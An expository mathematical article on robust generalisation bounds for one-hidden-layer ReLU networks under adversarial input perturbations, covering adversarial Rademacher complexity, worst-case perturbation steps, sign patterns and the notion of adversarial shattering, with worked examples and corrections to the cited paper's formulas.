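# Adversarial shattering: counting the sign patterns of robust neural networks to bound their generalisation

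## Robust generalisation and the tools for bounding it

Adversarial shattering is a notion from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a model's performance on its training data predicts its performance on new data. It applies when an adversary sees the trained model and shifts each input slightly to cause an error. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) introduced it for neural networks with a single hidden layer in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*. Each neuron in the hidden layer is on, off or exactly at the boundary between the two, and the neurons' states at the input the adversary chooses form a sign pattern. They proposed counting the patterns that a training sample produces and using the count to bound how much worse the network can do under attack on new data than on the training sample.

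### The gap between training and test

The usual defence against such an adversary is adversarial training. At each step, an attack algorithm searches for a small, damaging change to every training image, and the optimiser then adjusts the network to classify the changed images correctly. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back within a set distance of the original whenever it goes beyond that limit.

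Networks can learn to withstand an attack on their training images and still fail against the same attack on new images. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) report that a residual network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, had about 96% accuracy on perturbed training images and 47% on perturbed test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, ran the same kind of experiment and also measured accuracy on unperturbed test images, which was about 87%. This suggests that the network had learned to recognise the objects and that mainly its robustness failed to generalise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they found only a small gap between robust training and test accuracy.

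Training for too long is one cause of poor robust generalisation. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network whose robust test error was 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate but rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even as the robust training loss kept falling. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that this overfitting is worse when the adversary may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range than when the limit is 2/255.

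The gap has since shrunk but not closed. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD training and measured 49.46% robust test accuracy, 25 points below its robust training accuracy. Five other forms of adversarial training left gaps of 8 to 17 points. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on a wider network and found gaps of 2.9 to 10.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 to 19.7 points on ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection of photographs. Their own method had the smallest gap on both datasets.

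A small gap does not prove that a network is robust. Zhang and colleagues also tested a network trained without perturbed images, and its gap was zero because the attack succeeded on training and test images alike. Judging robustness therefore also requires the test accuracy under attack. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, the best CIFAR-10 entry as of April 2026 reaches 73.71% on this measure, using 300 million extra synthetic images. The 2018 network whose adversarial training method later work followed reaches 44.04%.

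A result of Schmidt and colleagues is consistent with the idea that more data should help. They took two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and chose the spread so that a single example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier with 1% error. Learning a classifier that also withstands changes of up to ε in every coordinate requires a number of examples that grows like ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the learning algorithm. The result is specific to that distribution, so a bound for a given class of networks on arbitrary data needs other tools.

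### Adversarial loss and Rademacher complexity

A sample S consists of m examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m), drawn independently from one distribution, where each x is a vector of d numbers and each label y is +1 or −1. A model f maps x to a real number, whose sign is the predicted label. The product y·f(x), called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right, and its absolute value is larger when the model is more confident. A loss function ℓ turns the margin into a penalty between 0 and c.

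The adversary may move x to any x′ within distance ε, the perturbation budget, measured in some norm ‖·‖_r. The adversarial loss is the largest penalty that results:

ℓ̃_f(x, y) = sup { ℓ(y·f(x′)) : ‖x′ − x‖_r ≤ ε }.

Let R̃_S(f) be its average over the training sample and R̃(f) its expected value on a new example. The robust generalisation gap is R̃(f) − R̃_S(f). The percentages above estimate this gap for a loss that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. They are only estimates because an attack algorithm can miss the worst perturbation.

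Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of functions can fit noise. Toss a fair coin for each example to get random signs σ₁, …, σ_m, each +1 or −1, and look for the function in the class H whose values agree best with the signs. The average agreement over all tosses is the empirical Rademacher complexity:

ℜ_S(H) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/m) Σ σ_i h(z_i) ],

where z_i is the i-th example. A class with a single function scores 0, because random signs cancel on average. A class that can take any combination of the values 0 and 1 on the sample scores 1/2. The link with overfitting is easiest to see by splitting a sample at random into two halves. If the class can follow random signs, it contains some function with low loss on one half and high loss on the other, and a learner who saw only the first half might well choose it.

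Adversarial Rademacher complexity is the same quantity with adversarial losses in place of ordinary ones. Yin and colleagues introduced it concurrently with Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*. Awasthi and colleagues use it in their robust margin bound. For a class F of models and any δ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every f in F satisfies

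R̃(f) ≤ R̃_S(f) + (2/ρ)·ℜ_S(ℓ̃_F) + 3c·√( log(2/δ) / (2m) ),

where ℓ̃_F is the set of adversarial losses of the models in F. The first term on the right is what adversarial training tries to make small. The second is the price of having chosen f after seeing the data: it depends on the whole class, so the inequality covers whichever model the training procedure returns. The third allows for an unlucky sample, and it is usually minor. With c = 1, a sample of 50,000 and δ = 0.01 it comes to about 0.022, or two percentage points. If the bound is to account for a gap of 25 points, nearly all of it must come from the complexity term.

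The factor 2/ρ should be 2. The parameter ρ is defined only for the ρ-margin loss, which equals 1 for margins below 0, falls linearly to 0 at margin ρ and stays there. It has no meaning for a general loss, and *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states the inequality with the standard factor of 2. The printed bound is merely looser than the standard one when ρ is below 1, but when ρ is above 1 it is tighter than the usual proof justifies. The factor 1/ρ enters in the next step, where the loss drops out of the calculation.

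Yin and colleagues point out that Rademacher complexity also gives a lower bound, up to constants, on the largest generalisation gap that any function in the class is likely to have. It is therefore close to the best possible measure for the class as a whole, but a particular trained network may have a far smaller gap than the worst function in the class.

### From the largest loss to the smallest margin

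The supremum inside the adversarial loss is awkward, since it sits within a second supremum over the class. Two steps simplify it.

Suppose that ℓ is non-increasing, so that a larger margin never costs more. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all have this property. The adversary then does most harm by making the margin as small as possible, whatever the exact shape of ℓ:

sup ℓ(y·f(x′)) = ℓ( inf y·f(x′) ),

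with x′ ranging over the same ball on both sides. For a correctly labelled example with y = +1 this means pushing f down; with y = −1 it means pushing f up.

The second step is Talagrand's contraction lemma. If ℓ never changes by more than L times the change in its argument (it is L-Lipschitz), then applying ℓ to every function in a class multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most L. Hence

ℜ_S(ℓ̃_F) ≤ L·ℜ_S(F̃), where F̃ contains the functions (x, y) ↦ inf { y·f(x′) : ‖x′ − x‖_r ≤ ε }.

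The ρ-margin loss has slope at most 1/ρ, so L = 1/ρ, and the complexity term becomes (2/ρ)·ℜ_S(F̃). A wider margin (larger ρ) shrinks this term but raises the training loss, because more examples fall short of the margin. The remaining factor, ℜ_S(F̃), depends only on the worst-case outputs and measures how well they can follow random signs.

### Shattering, growth functions and Sauer's lemma

An older way to measure a class of two-valued functions is to count the subsets it can pick out from a finite set of points. A half-plane, for example, picks out the points inside it. A family of sets, such as all half-planes, shatters the points if it can pick out every subset, including the empty set and the whole set.

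Half-planes shatter any three points that do not lie on a line, because a straight cut can isolate any one point or any two, so all eight subsets occur. They can never shatter four points. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no half-plane contains the three corners and leaves out the middle point. If the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no half-plane contains two opposite corners and leaves out the other two. In either arrangement, half-planes pick out only 14 of the 16 subsets.

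The growth function of a family gives, for each m, the largest number of subsets that the family can pick out from m points. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters, here 3. Sauer's lemma connects the two. If the VC dimension is D, the growth function at m is at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, D),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. For fixed D this sum grows like m to the power D, whereas the number of all subsets doubles with each new point. Failing to shatter sets of just one size, D + 1, is enough to rule out exponential growth for good.

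| Points in general position | Subsets that half-planes pick out | Sauer's bound, D = 3 | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 92 | 176 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 9,902 | 166,751 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

For half-planes, the bound is loose by a factor of 17 at a hundred points, but the only geometric information it needs is the number D. Awasthi and colleagues want a similar argument for sign patterns, in which neurons take the place of the points and perturbed examples divide them.

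### Networks with one hidden layer, and why one would count

The networks in question compute

f(x) = Σ u_j (w_j·x)₊, summed over the neurons j = 1, …, n,

where (z)₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each neuron has a weight vector w_j and an output weight u_j, and the class contains all networks with ‖u‖₁ ≤ Λ and ‖w_j‖_p ≤ W for every j. The first condition caps the sum of the absolute output weights, so that adding neurons spreads a fixed total more thinly instead of enlarging it. Here ‖w‖_p is the p-th root of Σ|w_k|^p, and p need not equal the r in which the adversary's budget is measured.

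The dual of the norm ‖·‖_r is ‖·‖_r*, where 1/r + 1/r* = 1. The largest change in w·x from moving x a distance ε in the r-norm is ε‖w‖_r*.

For a purely linear model w·x the adversary's problem is thereby solved: the smallest margin is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_r*. Awasthi and colleagues derive from this that the adversary raises the Rademacher complexity of the linear class with ‖w‖_p ≤ W by at most

(εW / (2√m)) · max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)).

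When 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1, the bound does not depend on the dimension d, and robustness adds little to it. Their general bound for the network class is much worse because it has a factor that grows like √(dn), so wider inputs and wider hidden layers both require more data.

Yet a ReLU network is piecewise linear. For example, a network on the plane could have two neurons with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1. It computes x₁ − x₂ where both coordinates of x are positive, because both neurons are on there. It computes x₁ where only the first coordinate is positive, −x₂ where only the second is, and 0 elsewhere. In general, if P is the set of neurons that are on, the network computes v·x, where v = Σ u_j w_j, summed over P. The two norm conditions guarantee that ‖v‖_p ≤ ΛW for every P, regardless of its size.

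If the sample points fall into a few groups, each with its own sign pattern at the perturbed inputs, the network acts within each group as one linear function of bounded norm. The complexity of such functions is known. The non-linear class can then be treated as finitely many linear ones, and the number of patterns can replace the factor in d and n. This helps only if the number of patterns is small. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, and a sample of m points can exhibit up to m of them. If it exhibits m, each point is in its own group and the grouping gains nothing.

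## The worst-case perturbation of a ReLU network

Counting sign patterns requires knowing where the adversary moves each input. The perturbed input is x′ = x + εs, where the step s satisfies ‖s‖_r ≤ 1. The adversary chooses the step that minimises the margin y·f(x + εs). A formula gives this step for a linear function, and almost the same formula works for a single ReLU. With several ReLUs in a hidden layer, the best step depends on which neurons are on after the step.

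### Linear functions

For f(x) = w·x, the smallest margin is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_r*, as already noted. The step changes the margin by εy(w·s), and Hölder's inequality gives |w·s| ≤ ‖w‖_r*. For 1 < r < ∞, the adversary reaches this limit with the step whose coordinates are

s_k = −y · sgn(w_k) · |w_k|^(r*−1) / ‖w‖_r*^(r*−1).

When r = 2, the adversary moves the input straight along w or against it. When r = ∞, the adversary moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction helps the attack, which changes the input's dot product with w by ε times the sum of the |w_k|. When r = 1, the adversary can put the whole perturbation into the coordinate whose weight is largest in absolute value. The formula for the minimum also holds in the extreme cases r = 1 and r = ∞.

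Every example loses the same amount of margin, ε‖w‖_r*, wherever it lies and whatever its label. This limits how far the adversary can raise the Rademacher complexity. With random signs σ_i, the lost margin changes the agreement between w and the signs by ε‖w‖_r* times the average of the σ_i, and the average of m random signs is typically about 1/√m in size. The largest value of ‖w‖_r* when ‖w‖_p ≤ W is WD, where D = max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)) is the dimension factor from the upper bound. If p ≤ r*, a vector with one non-zero coordinate attains this maximum, and D = 1. If p > r*, a vector with d equal coordinates attains it, and D grows with the dimension.

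The adversary therefore adds at most εWD / (2√m) to the complexity of the linear class F, since the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. Awasthi and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the worst-case class F̃:

ℜ_S(F̃) ≥ max( ℜ_S(F), εWD / (2√(2m)) ).

Reversing all the random signs, or replacing w by −w, leaves the expected supremum unchanged. Averaging two such versions cancels either the data term or the adversary's term, and what remains is a lower bound. The upper and lower bounds never differ by more than a factor of 1 + √2, about 2.4. Yin and colleagues had proved a result of the same form for r = ∞, but the adversary's term in their upper bound was twice as large.

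MNIST images have 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. If the adversary may change every pixel by up to ε (r = ∞), then D = √784 = 28 for p = 2 and D = 1 for p = 1. If p = 2, ε = 0.1 and every image has Euclidean norm 10, the ordinary complexity is at most 10W/√m and the adversary adds at most 1.4W/√m. For the same ε and p = 1, the adversary adds at most 0.05W/√m.

This comparison holds W fixed, which favours p = 1. A classifier that weights all pixels equally and has 2-norm W has 1-norm 28W. Raising the 1-norm limit by a factor of 28 to include this classifier would remove the advantage. Limiting the 1-norm helps when a classifier with a few large weights is good enough. In experiments with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 MNIST images at a time, Yin and colleagues found that penalising the 1-norm could reduce the adversarial generalisation error.

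### A single ReLU

The function (z)₊ never decreases as z grows, so the adversary's best step for one ReLU is the same as for the linear function inside it. The worst-case margin is

y(w·x − εy‖w‖_r*)₊.

The attack affects the two labels differently because the ReLU is flat for negative inputs. The table shows the margin before and after the attack when ε‖w‖_r* = 1.

| w·x | Margin for y = +1 | Margin for y = −1 |
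|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 → 0 | −0.5 → −1.5 |
| 3 | 3 → 2 | −3 → −4 |

On a positive example, the adversary cannot reduce the margin any further once the neuron is off. On a negative example, the adversary can reduce the margin unless w·x is so far below zero that no permitted perturbation can turn the neuron on.

Positive examples close to the origin drop out of the complexity altogether. If ‖x‖_r ≤ ε, the adversary can move x to the origin, where the neuron outputs 0 whatever its weights. The worst-case margin is then 0 for every w in the class, and a constant cannot follow random signs. Negative examples near the origin remain, because their worst-case margin still depends on w. Let T be the set of sample points that are negative or have norm above ε. Awasthi and colleagues bound the adversarial Rademacher complexity of the single ReLU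 by

ℜ_T(F) + εWD / (2√m).

As printed, this bound can get worse when points drop out, because ℜ_T(F) is an average over T alone and a smaller sample usually has a higher complexity. The proof gives a tighter bound, in which ℜ_T(F) is multiplied by |T|/m. Suppose that p = 2 and that 2,500 of 10,000 points remain, all with Euclidean norm B. The usual estimate of ℜ_T(F) is WB/50, and the extra factor reduces it to WB/200. Even so, dropping the other points reduces the complexity only slightly when ε is much smaller than B, because those points all lie within ε of the origin and contributed little to the ordinary complexity.

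Awasthi and colleagues also give a lower bound for the single ReLU:

(W / (2√2 m)) · sup over ‖a‖_p = 1 of √( Σ (a·x_i − εy_i‖a‖_r*)₊² ).

The lower bound comes from fixing a direction a and varying only the length of w. The best length is W if the ReLU's outputs agree on balance with the random signs, and 0 otherwise. Khintchine's inequality then bounds the average agreement from below by the square root of the sum of the squared outputs.

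The dimension factor D can also appear in the lower bound. If a is the direction with the largest r*-norm, which is D, and k sample points keep an input of at least δεD to the ReLU after the attack, then the lower bound is at least WδεD√k/(2√2 m). The paper prints k in place of √k, which cannot be right because with k = m the lower bound would stay constant as the sample grew and would eventually exceed the upper bound. With √k, and k a fixed share of m, both bounds contain a term in D that falls like 1/√m. Awasthi and colleagues leave open how close the two bounds are in general.

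### Why a hidden layer has no simple formula

When a network has several neurons, the same step is applied to all of them. Suppose two neurons have orthonormal weight vectors and output weights of 1, the label is positive, and each neuron outputs 10 at a given input. A step of Euclidean length 1 can lower either neuron's output to 9, but not both. The worst-case step moves equally against both weight vectors, which lowers each output by about 0.71 and the total from 20 to about 18.59. Adding the separate minimum of each neuron would give 18, which is too low.

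The ReLU makes the worst-case perturbation harder to find, because the best direction depends on which neurons are on after the step, and that depends on the step itself. Each neuron contributes y·u_j(w_j·x′)₊ to the margin, which is convex in x′ if y·u_j is positive and concave if it is negative. If all the contributions are convex, standard methods find the minimum efficiently. In general, some are convex and others concave, and as Yin and colleagues point out, computing the adversarial loss of a network with even one hidden layer means maximising a non-concave function.

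Finding the worst perturbation within a box is NP-hard for a large class of ReLU networks. An appendix to *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves this, based on a construction by Katz and colleagues. There is a sharper result for networks with one hidden layer. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that deciding whether such a network has a positive output anywhere is W[1]-hard in the input dimension d, even for networks without biases (constants added to the neurons' inputs). Under standard assumptions, this rules out any algorithm whose running time is some function of d multiplied by a polynomial of fixed degree in the size of the network.

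The obvious algorithm lists the regions of input space on which the network is linear, at most about n^d of them, and solves a linear programme in each. Froese and colleagues show that this algorithm is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long it takes to solve logical satisfiability problems.

A fast algorithm for the adversary's problem would also quickly decide whether a ReLU network f without biases is positive anywhere. Without biases, f(λx) = λf(x) for every λ > 0, so the sign of the output depends only on the direction of the input. Take any x with ‖x‖₂ = ε. The Euclidean ball of radius ε around x touches the origin and contains a point in every direction on its side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to x. The ball around −x does the same for the other side. Since f is continuous, it cannot be positive only on the plane.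 Therefore f is positive somewhere exactly when its maximum over at least one of the two balls is positive.

However, a generalisation bound can be proved without computing the worst step, and knowing the step's form may be enough. Awasthi and colleagues describe this form for networks with one hidden layer. Xiao and colleagues class this approach as analysis of the "optimal attack" and consider it limited to networks with at most one hidden layer, because closed forms become intractable in deeper ones.

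### Using the whole budget

Awasthi and colleagues prove that if ‖x‖_r ≥ ε or n < d, some best step s has length ‖s‖_r = 1, so x′ lies on the sphere of radius ε around x. If neither condition holds, a best step moves x either to that sphere or exactly to the origin.

The proof removes one dimension at a time. Suppose a best step ends at a point x′ inside the ball. The network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, and a linear function can have a minimum in the interior of a region only if it is constant there. The adversary can therefore move x′ without changing the output until x′ reaches either the sphere or a point where some neuron j's input is zero. In the second case, the adversary keeps that input at zero and repeats the argument within the hyperplane w_j·x′ = 0. Each round either reaches the sphere or adds another hyperplane, independent of the earlier ones. After d hyperplanes,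 only the origin is left. Reaching it requires at least d neurons, and the origin is inside the ball only if ‖x‖_r < ε.

The scaling property f(λx) = λf(x) gives a shorter proof. If the minimum were at a point x′ ≠ 0 inside the ball and the margin there were not zero, stretching or shrinking x′ slightly would lower it further. So the margin must be zero, and it stays zero as the adversary moves x′ outwards along its ray to the sphere. This argument does not cover x′ = 0. In that case, if n < d, some direction is perpendicular to all the weight vectors, and the adversary can move along it from the origin to the sphere without changing the output. This proof also shows that whenever the worst-case margin is not zero, every best step uses the full budget.

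Both arguments for the case ‖x‖_r ≥ ε depend on the absence of biases. In one dimension, two neurons with biases can compute |x − 5| as (x − 5)₊ + (5 − x)₊. For the input x = 5, a positive label and ε = 1, the output is smallest at x itself, in the middle of the interval [4, 6]. Networks used in practice usually have biases, so the theorem does not apply to them directly unless n < d. The condition ‖x‖_r ≥ ε is milder, since an adversary could turn any image that violated it into a completely blank one.

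### How the sign pattern fixes the step

Let s* be a best step of full length, and sort the neurons by their inputs at x′ = x + εs*:

- P contains the neurons with w_j·x′ > 0,
- Z contains those with w_j·x′ = 0,
- N contains those with w_j·x′ < 0.

Take y = +1; for a negative label, reverse the sign of every u_j. Let v = Σ u_j w_j, summed over P. Let Π_Z be the orthogonal projection onto the span of the weight vectors in Z, and Π_⊥ the projection onto everything perpendicular to that span. For r = 2, Awasthi and colleagues derive

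s* = −( √(1 − ‖Π_Z x‖₂² / ε²) · Π_⊥v / ‖Π_⊥v‖₂ + (1/ε) Π_Z x ).

The formula splits the step into two orthogonal parts. The neurons in Z have input zero at x′, so the second term cancels the part of x that lies in the span of their weight vectors. This term has length ‖Π_Z x‖₂/ε. Since the whole step has length 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the first term, which is the square root in that term. The first term points in the direction that lowers the combined output of the neurons in P fastest without changing the inputs to the neurons in Z. The neurons in N contribute nothing to the output or to the formula.

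Substituting the step back into the network gives the worst-case output:

(Π_⊥v)·x − √(ε² − ‖Π_Z x‖₂²) · ‖Π_⊥v‖₂.

If Z is empty, this is v·x − ε‖v‖₂, exactly the result for a linear function with weights v.

The formula for s* divides by zero when Π_⊥v = 0. The worst-case output is then zero, because x′ is perpendicular to the span of Z and so v·x′ = (Π_⊥v)·x′ = 0. This happens, for example, when the input is so far on the off side of every neuron that no permitted step can turn any of them on. All permitted steps are then equally good, so the pattern does not determine a unique one. Awasthi and colleagues give a separate formula for an empty P, but it also divides by zero in this example.

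For other norms with 1 < r < ∞, the answer is less explicit. The adversary takes the best step against a linear function with weights

g = Σ u_j w_j over P + Σ t_j u_j w_j over Z,

where each t_j is a number between 0 and 1 that has to be chosen so that the inputs of the neurons in Z come out at zero. The step is the one given earlier for linear functions, with g in place of w. The paper prints the exponent r − 1 where it should have r* − 1, a slip that makes no difference when r = 2. For r = 3 and a linear function with weights (1, 2), the printed exponent leads to a step that changes the output by 2.24ε, whereas the best step changes it by 2.45ε.

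The theorem excludes r = ∞, the norm used for the per-pixel limits common in image experiments. Under this norm, the ball is a cube. If one coordinate of g is zero, the adversary can move that coordinate anywhere within the budget, so the sign pattern no longer determines a unique step.

### A neuron left exactly at zero

The adversary often has reason to make a neuron's input exactly zero. For example, let w₁ and w₂ be orthonormal, with u = (1, 1), y = +1, r = 2 and ε = 1, and let x = 0.1w₁ + 10w₂, so that neuron 1 is barely on and neuron 2 is strongly on. The adversary has three natural candidates for the best step.

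| Step | Input of neuron 1 | Input of neuron 2 | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −w₂ | 0.1 | 9 | 9.1 |
| −0.707w₁ − 0.707w₂ | −0.607 | 9.293 | 9.293 |
| −0.1w₁ − 0.995w₂ | 0 | 9.005 | 9.005 |

The first step lowers only neuron 2's input, although a small part of the step would be enough to switch neuron 1 off and reduce the output further. The second would be best if both neurons stayed on, but it pushes neuron 1's input far below zero, where lowering it further no longer reduces the output. The third uses just enough of its length to switch neuron 1 off and the rest to lower neuron 2's input. This step minimises the output, with P = {2}, Z = {1} and N empty. The formula gives the same step, since Π_Z x = 0.1w₁ and √(1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.995.

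For an input x = aw₁ + 10w₂, the adversary leaves neuron 1 exactly at zero whenever a is between 0 and 1/√2 (about 0.707), not only when a = 0.1. If a is negative, neuron 1 stays off and the best step is −w₂. If a is above 1/√2, both neurons stay on and the best step is the diagonal one. The zero doesn't come from any special alignment between the two weight vectors, since they are orthogonal.

Apart from special cases such as neurons with proportional weight vectors, this happens only to neurons for which y·u_j is positive. When y·u_j is negative, the margin has a concave corner where the neuron switches on. A minimum does not sit on a concave corner, so the best step lands on one side of it or the other. For example, change the output weights to u = (1, −1) and take x = 5w₁ − (√2 − 1)w₂. The adversary can leave neuron 2 off with the step −w₁, or turn it on with the step (w₂ − w₁)/√2. Both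 give an output of 4, and no other step does better. The two steps have different sign patterns, so the input's pattern is well defined only with a rule for breaking ties.

A non-empty Z also means that the pattern alone does not determine the step. In the first example, every a between 0 and 0.707 produces the same three sets, but the step is −0.1w₁ − 0.995w₂ for a = 0.1 and −0.5w₁ − 0.866w₂ for a = 0.5. The steps differ because they depend on Π_Z x, the part of the input in the span of the neurons at zero. This dependence matters for any proof that uses one perturbation per group. When Z is empty, Π_Z x vanishes, and all points with the same label and pattern share a step, which is −v/‖v‖₂ for a positive label and v/‖v‖₂ for a negative one, provided that v is not zero.

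## Sign patterns, partitions and adversarial shattering

Awasthi and colleagues base their bound on several counts of sign patterns and of the groups of examples that share a pattern. Some counts describe a single network and others describe the whole class of networks, but their symbols look similar.

### Patterns and partitions

The network has output weights u and weight vectors w₁, …, w_n, which are the columns of a matrix W (not the norm limit W). Let s_i be the adversary's best step for the example (x_i, y_i). The example's sign pattern is the triple (P_i, Z_i, N_i) of the sets of neurons whose inputs are positive, zero and negative at x_i + εs_i. Each neuron belongs to exactly one of these sets, so n neurons have 3ⁿ conceivable patterns, or 2ⁿ if no neuron's input is ever zero.

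The ε-adversarial growth function, Π_S(W), is the number of different triples that occur in the sample S. It is at most m, the number of examples. The name is slightly misleading because an ordinary growth function gives the largest possible count for every sample size, whereas Π_S(W) is one number for one network and one sample.

Grouping the examples by pattern partitions the sample, so Π_S(W) is also the number of groups. The partition contains less information than the patterns, since it shows which examples share a pattern but not what that pattern is. Renumbering the neurons, for instance, changes the patterns but not the partition.

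Awasthi and colleagues then let the weights range over the whole class. Π*_S is the largest number of groups into which any single network divides the sample, and C*_S is the number of different partitions the class produces.

The case of one neuron, no perturbation (ε = 0) and three points x₁, x₂, x₃ in the plane can be solved by hand. The points lie in different directions from the origin, spanning less than 180° and numbered in angular order. The neuron is at zero on the line through the origin perpendicular to its weight vector, on at one side and off at the other. Rotating the weight vector rotates this line and gives the following partitions.

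| Position of the line | Partition of the sample | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the fan of three points | {x₁, x₂, x₃} | 1 |
| Through x₁, or between x₁ and x₂ | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃} | 2 |
| Through x₂ | {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₃} | 3 |
| Between x₂ and x₃, or through x₃ | {x₁, x₂}, {x₃} | 2 |

Hence Π*_S = 3 and C*_S = 4. Three points have five partitions, but the one that groups x₁ with x₃ and puts x₂ alone never occurs. The maximum here depends on exceptional weights, because Π_S(W) is 1 or 2 for almost every weight vector and reaches 3 only when the line passes exactly through x₂.

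Awasthi and colleagues also use "partition" in a second sense. They describe Π*_S as the maximum number of partitions of the weight vectors that the data can induce, where a partition is the split of the neurons into P, Z and N that one example produces. This gives the same number, because each group of examples corresponds to one split of the neurons. C*_S, however, counts partitions of the sample.

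Neither Π*_S nor C*_S depends on the class's limits on the weight norms. Multiplying all the weight vectors, or all the output weights, by a positive number rescales the network's output but changes neither the best step nor any sign. Any network's weights can therefore be scaled down to meet the limits without changing its patterns. Multiplying every input and ε by the same positive number also leaves the patterns unchanged, so only the size of ε relative to the data matters. A bound on Π*_S for the whole class therefore has to come from the number of neurons, the labelled sample and the relative size of ε.

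### Four points and two neurons

Let w₁ and w₂ be orthonormal and let u = (1, 1). Each point is given by its two neuron inputs, (w₁·x, w₂·x). The sample is (10, 0.1), (3, 3), (3, −1) and (−1, −1), all with label +1. The adversary measures distance in the Euclidean norm.

| Point | Pattern for ε = 0 | Best step for ε = 1 | Neuron inputs after the step | Pattern for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1) | P = {1, 2} | (−0.995, −0.1) | (9.005, 0) | P = {1}, Z = {2} |
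| (3, 3) | P = {1, 2} | (−0.707, −0.707) | (2.293, 2.293) | P = {1, 2} |
| (3, −1) | P = {1}, N = {2} | (−1, 0) | (2, −1) | P = {1}, N = {2} |
| (−1, −1) | N = {1, 2} | any, e.g. (−1, 0) | (−2, −1) | N = {1, 2} |

A perturbation budget can raise the count Π_S(W). Without an adversary, (10, 0.1) and (3, 3) share a pattern, so Π_S(W) = 3 and the partition has one pair and two single points. With a budget of 1, the adversary switches neuron 2 off at (10, 0.1) but can't do so at (3, 3). This splits the pair, so every point has its own pattern and Π_S(W) = 4.

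In this sample, the count rises only because "zero" and "off" are treated as separate states. After the perturbation, (10, 0.1) and (3, −1) both have P = {1} and differ only in whether neuron 2 is in Z or N. Merging the two states would bring the count back to 3. The distinction is still useful, because the adversary takes different steps at these two points. The budget can also raise the count when patterns are distinguished only by P. For example, a sample containing only (10, 0.1) and (3, 3) has one set P for ε = 0 and two for ε = 1.

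Awasthi and colleagues call W ε-adversarially shattered if every subset of the n neurons is P_i for some example. The definition uses only P, so the neurons outside P_i may be off or at zero. The four points do not shatter the two neurons, because no point has P = {2}. Adding the point (−1, 3) supplies this subset, since the adversary's best step there leaves neuron 1 off and neuron 2 on.

A set of n neurons can therefore have 2ⁿ patterns without being shattered, whereas in the ordinary theory a set of n objects has 2ⁿ labellings exactly when it is shattered. Here two neurons have 2² = 4 patterns without being shattered, and adding (−1, 3) to the sample gives them a fifth. The usual equivalence holds if no neuron is ever at zero. Awasthi and colleagues consider only this case in an appendix, where shattering means that every split of the neurons into P and N occurs. They state that orthogonal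 weight vectors always belong to this case, but the point (10, 0.1) is a counterexample.

Shattering n neurons takes at least 2ⁿ examples, one for each subset. A sample of 50,000 can therefore shatter at most 15 neurons, whatever the budget.

### Examples that label neurons

Ordinary shattering fixes a set of examples and considers all the ways hypotheses can label them, while adversarial shattering fixes a set of weight vectors and considers all the ways examples can label them as on, zero or off. Awasthi and colleagues describe this as viewing the weight vectors as examples and the sample points as hyperplanes. For ε = 0 this exchange is natural because w·x is symmetric in w and x, so x is on the positive side of the hyperplane perpendicular to w exactly when w is on the positive side of the hyperplane perpendicular to x.

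The reversal is easier to see in a matrix. In *Primal and Dual Combinatorial Dimensions*, Kleer and Simon (2021) give each function a row and each input a column, and each entry is the function's value at that input. The rows shatter a set of columns if every combination of 0s and 1s occurs in those columns. Transposing the matrix swaps functions and inputs, which turns ordinary, or primal, shattering into dual shattering. Adversarial shattering has the dual arrangement, with a row for each example and a column for each neuron, so Π_S(W) is the number of different rows.

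*Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (Hu, Jayant and colleagues, 2026) defines a growth function for dual shattering. It is the largest number of distinct patterns (g₁(x), …, g_t(x)) that any choice of t functions g₁, …, g_t from a class can produce as x ranges over all possible inputs. For ε = 0 this is the closest standard counterpart of Π*_S, which is likewise a maximum over the weights. However, Π*_S uses only inputs from the training sample and allows each neuron three states instead of two.

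The primal and dual VC dimensions can be very different. The class of all 256 two-valued functions on eight inputs shatters all eight inputs, so its VC dimension is 8. Its dual VC dimension, the largest number of functions that the inputs can shatter, is only 3, because shattering four functions would take 16 inputs. Both papers recall a result of Assouad (1983) that the dual dimension is less than 2^(D+1), where D is the primal dimension, and that the same bound holds with the roles exchanged. For half-spaces through the origin, both dimensions equal d because w·x is symmetric in w and x.

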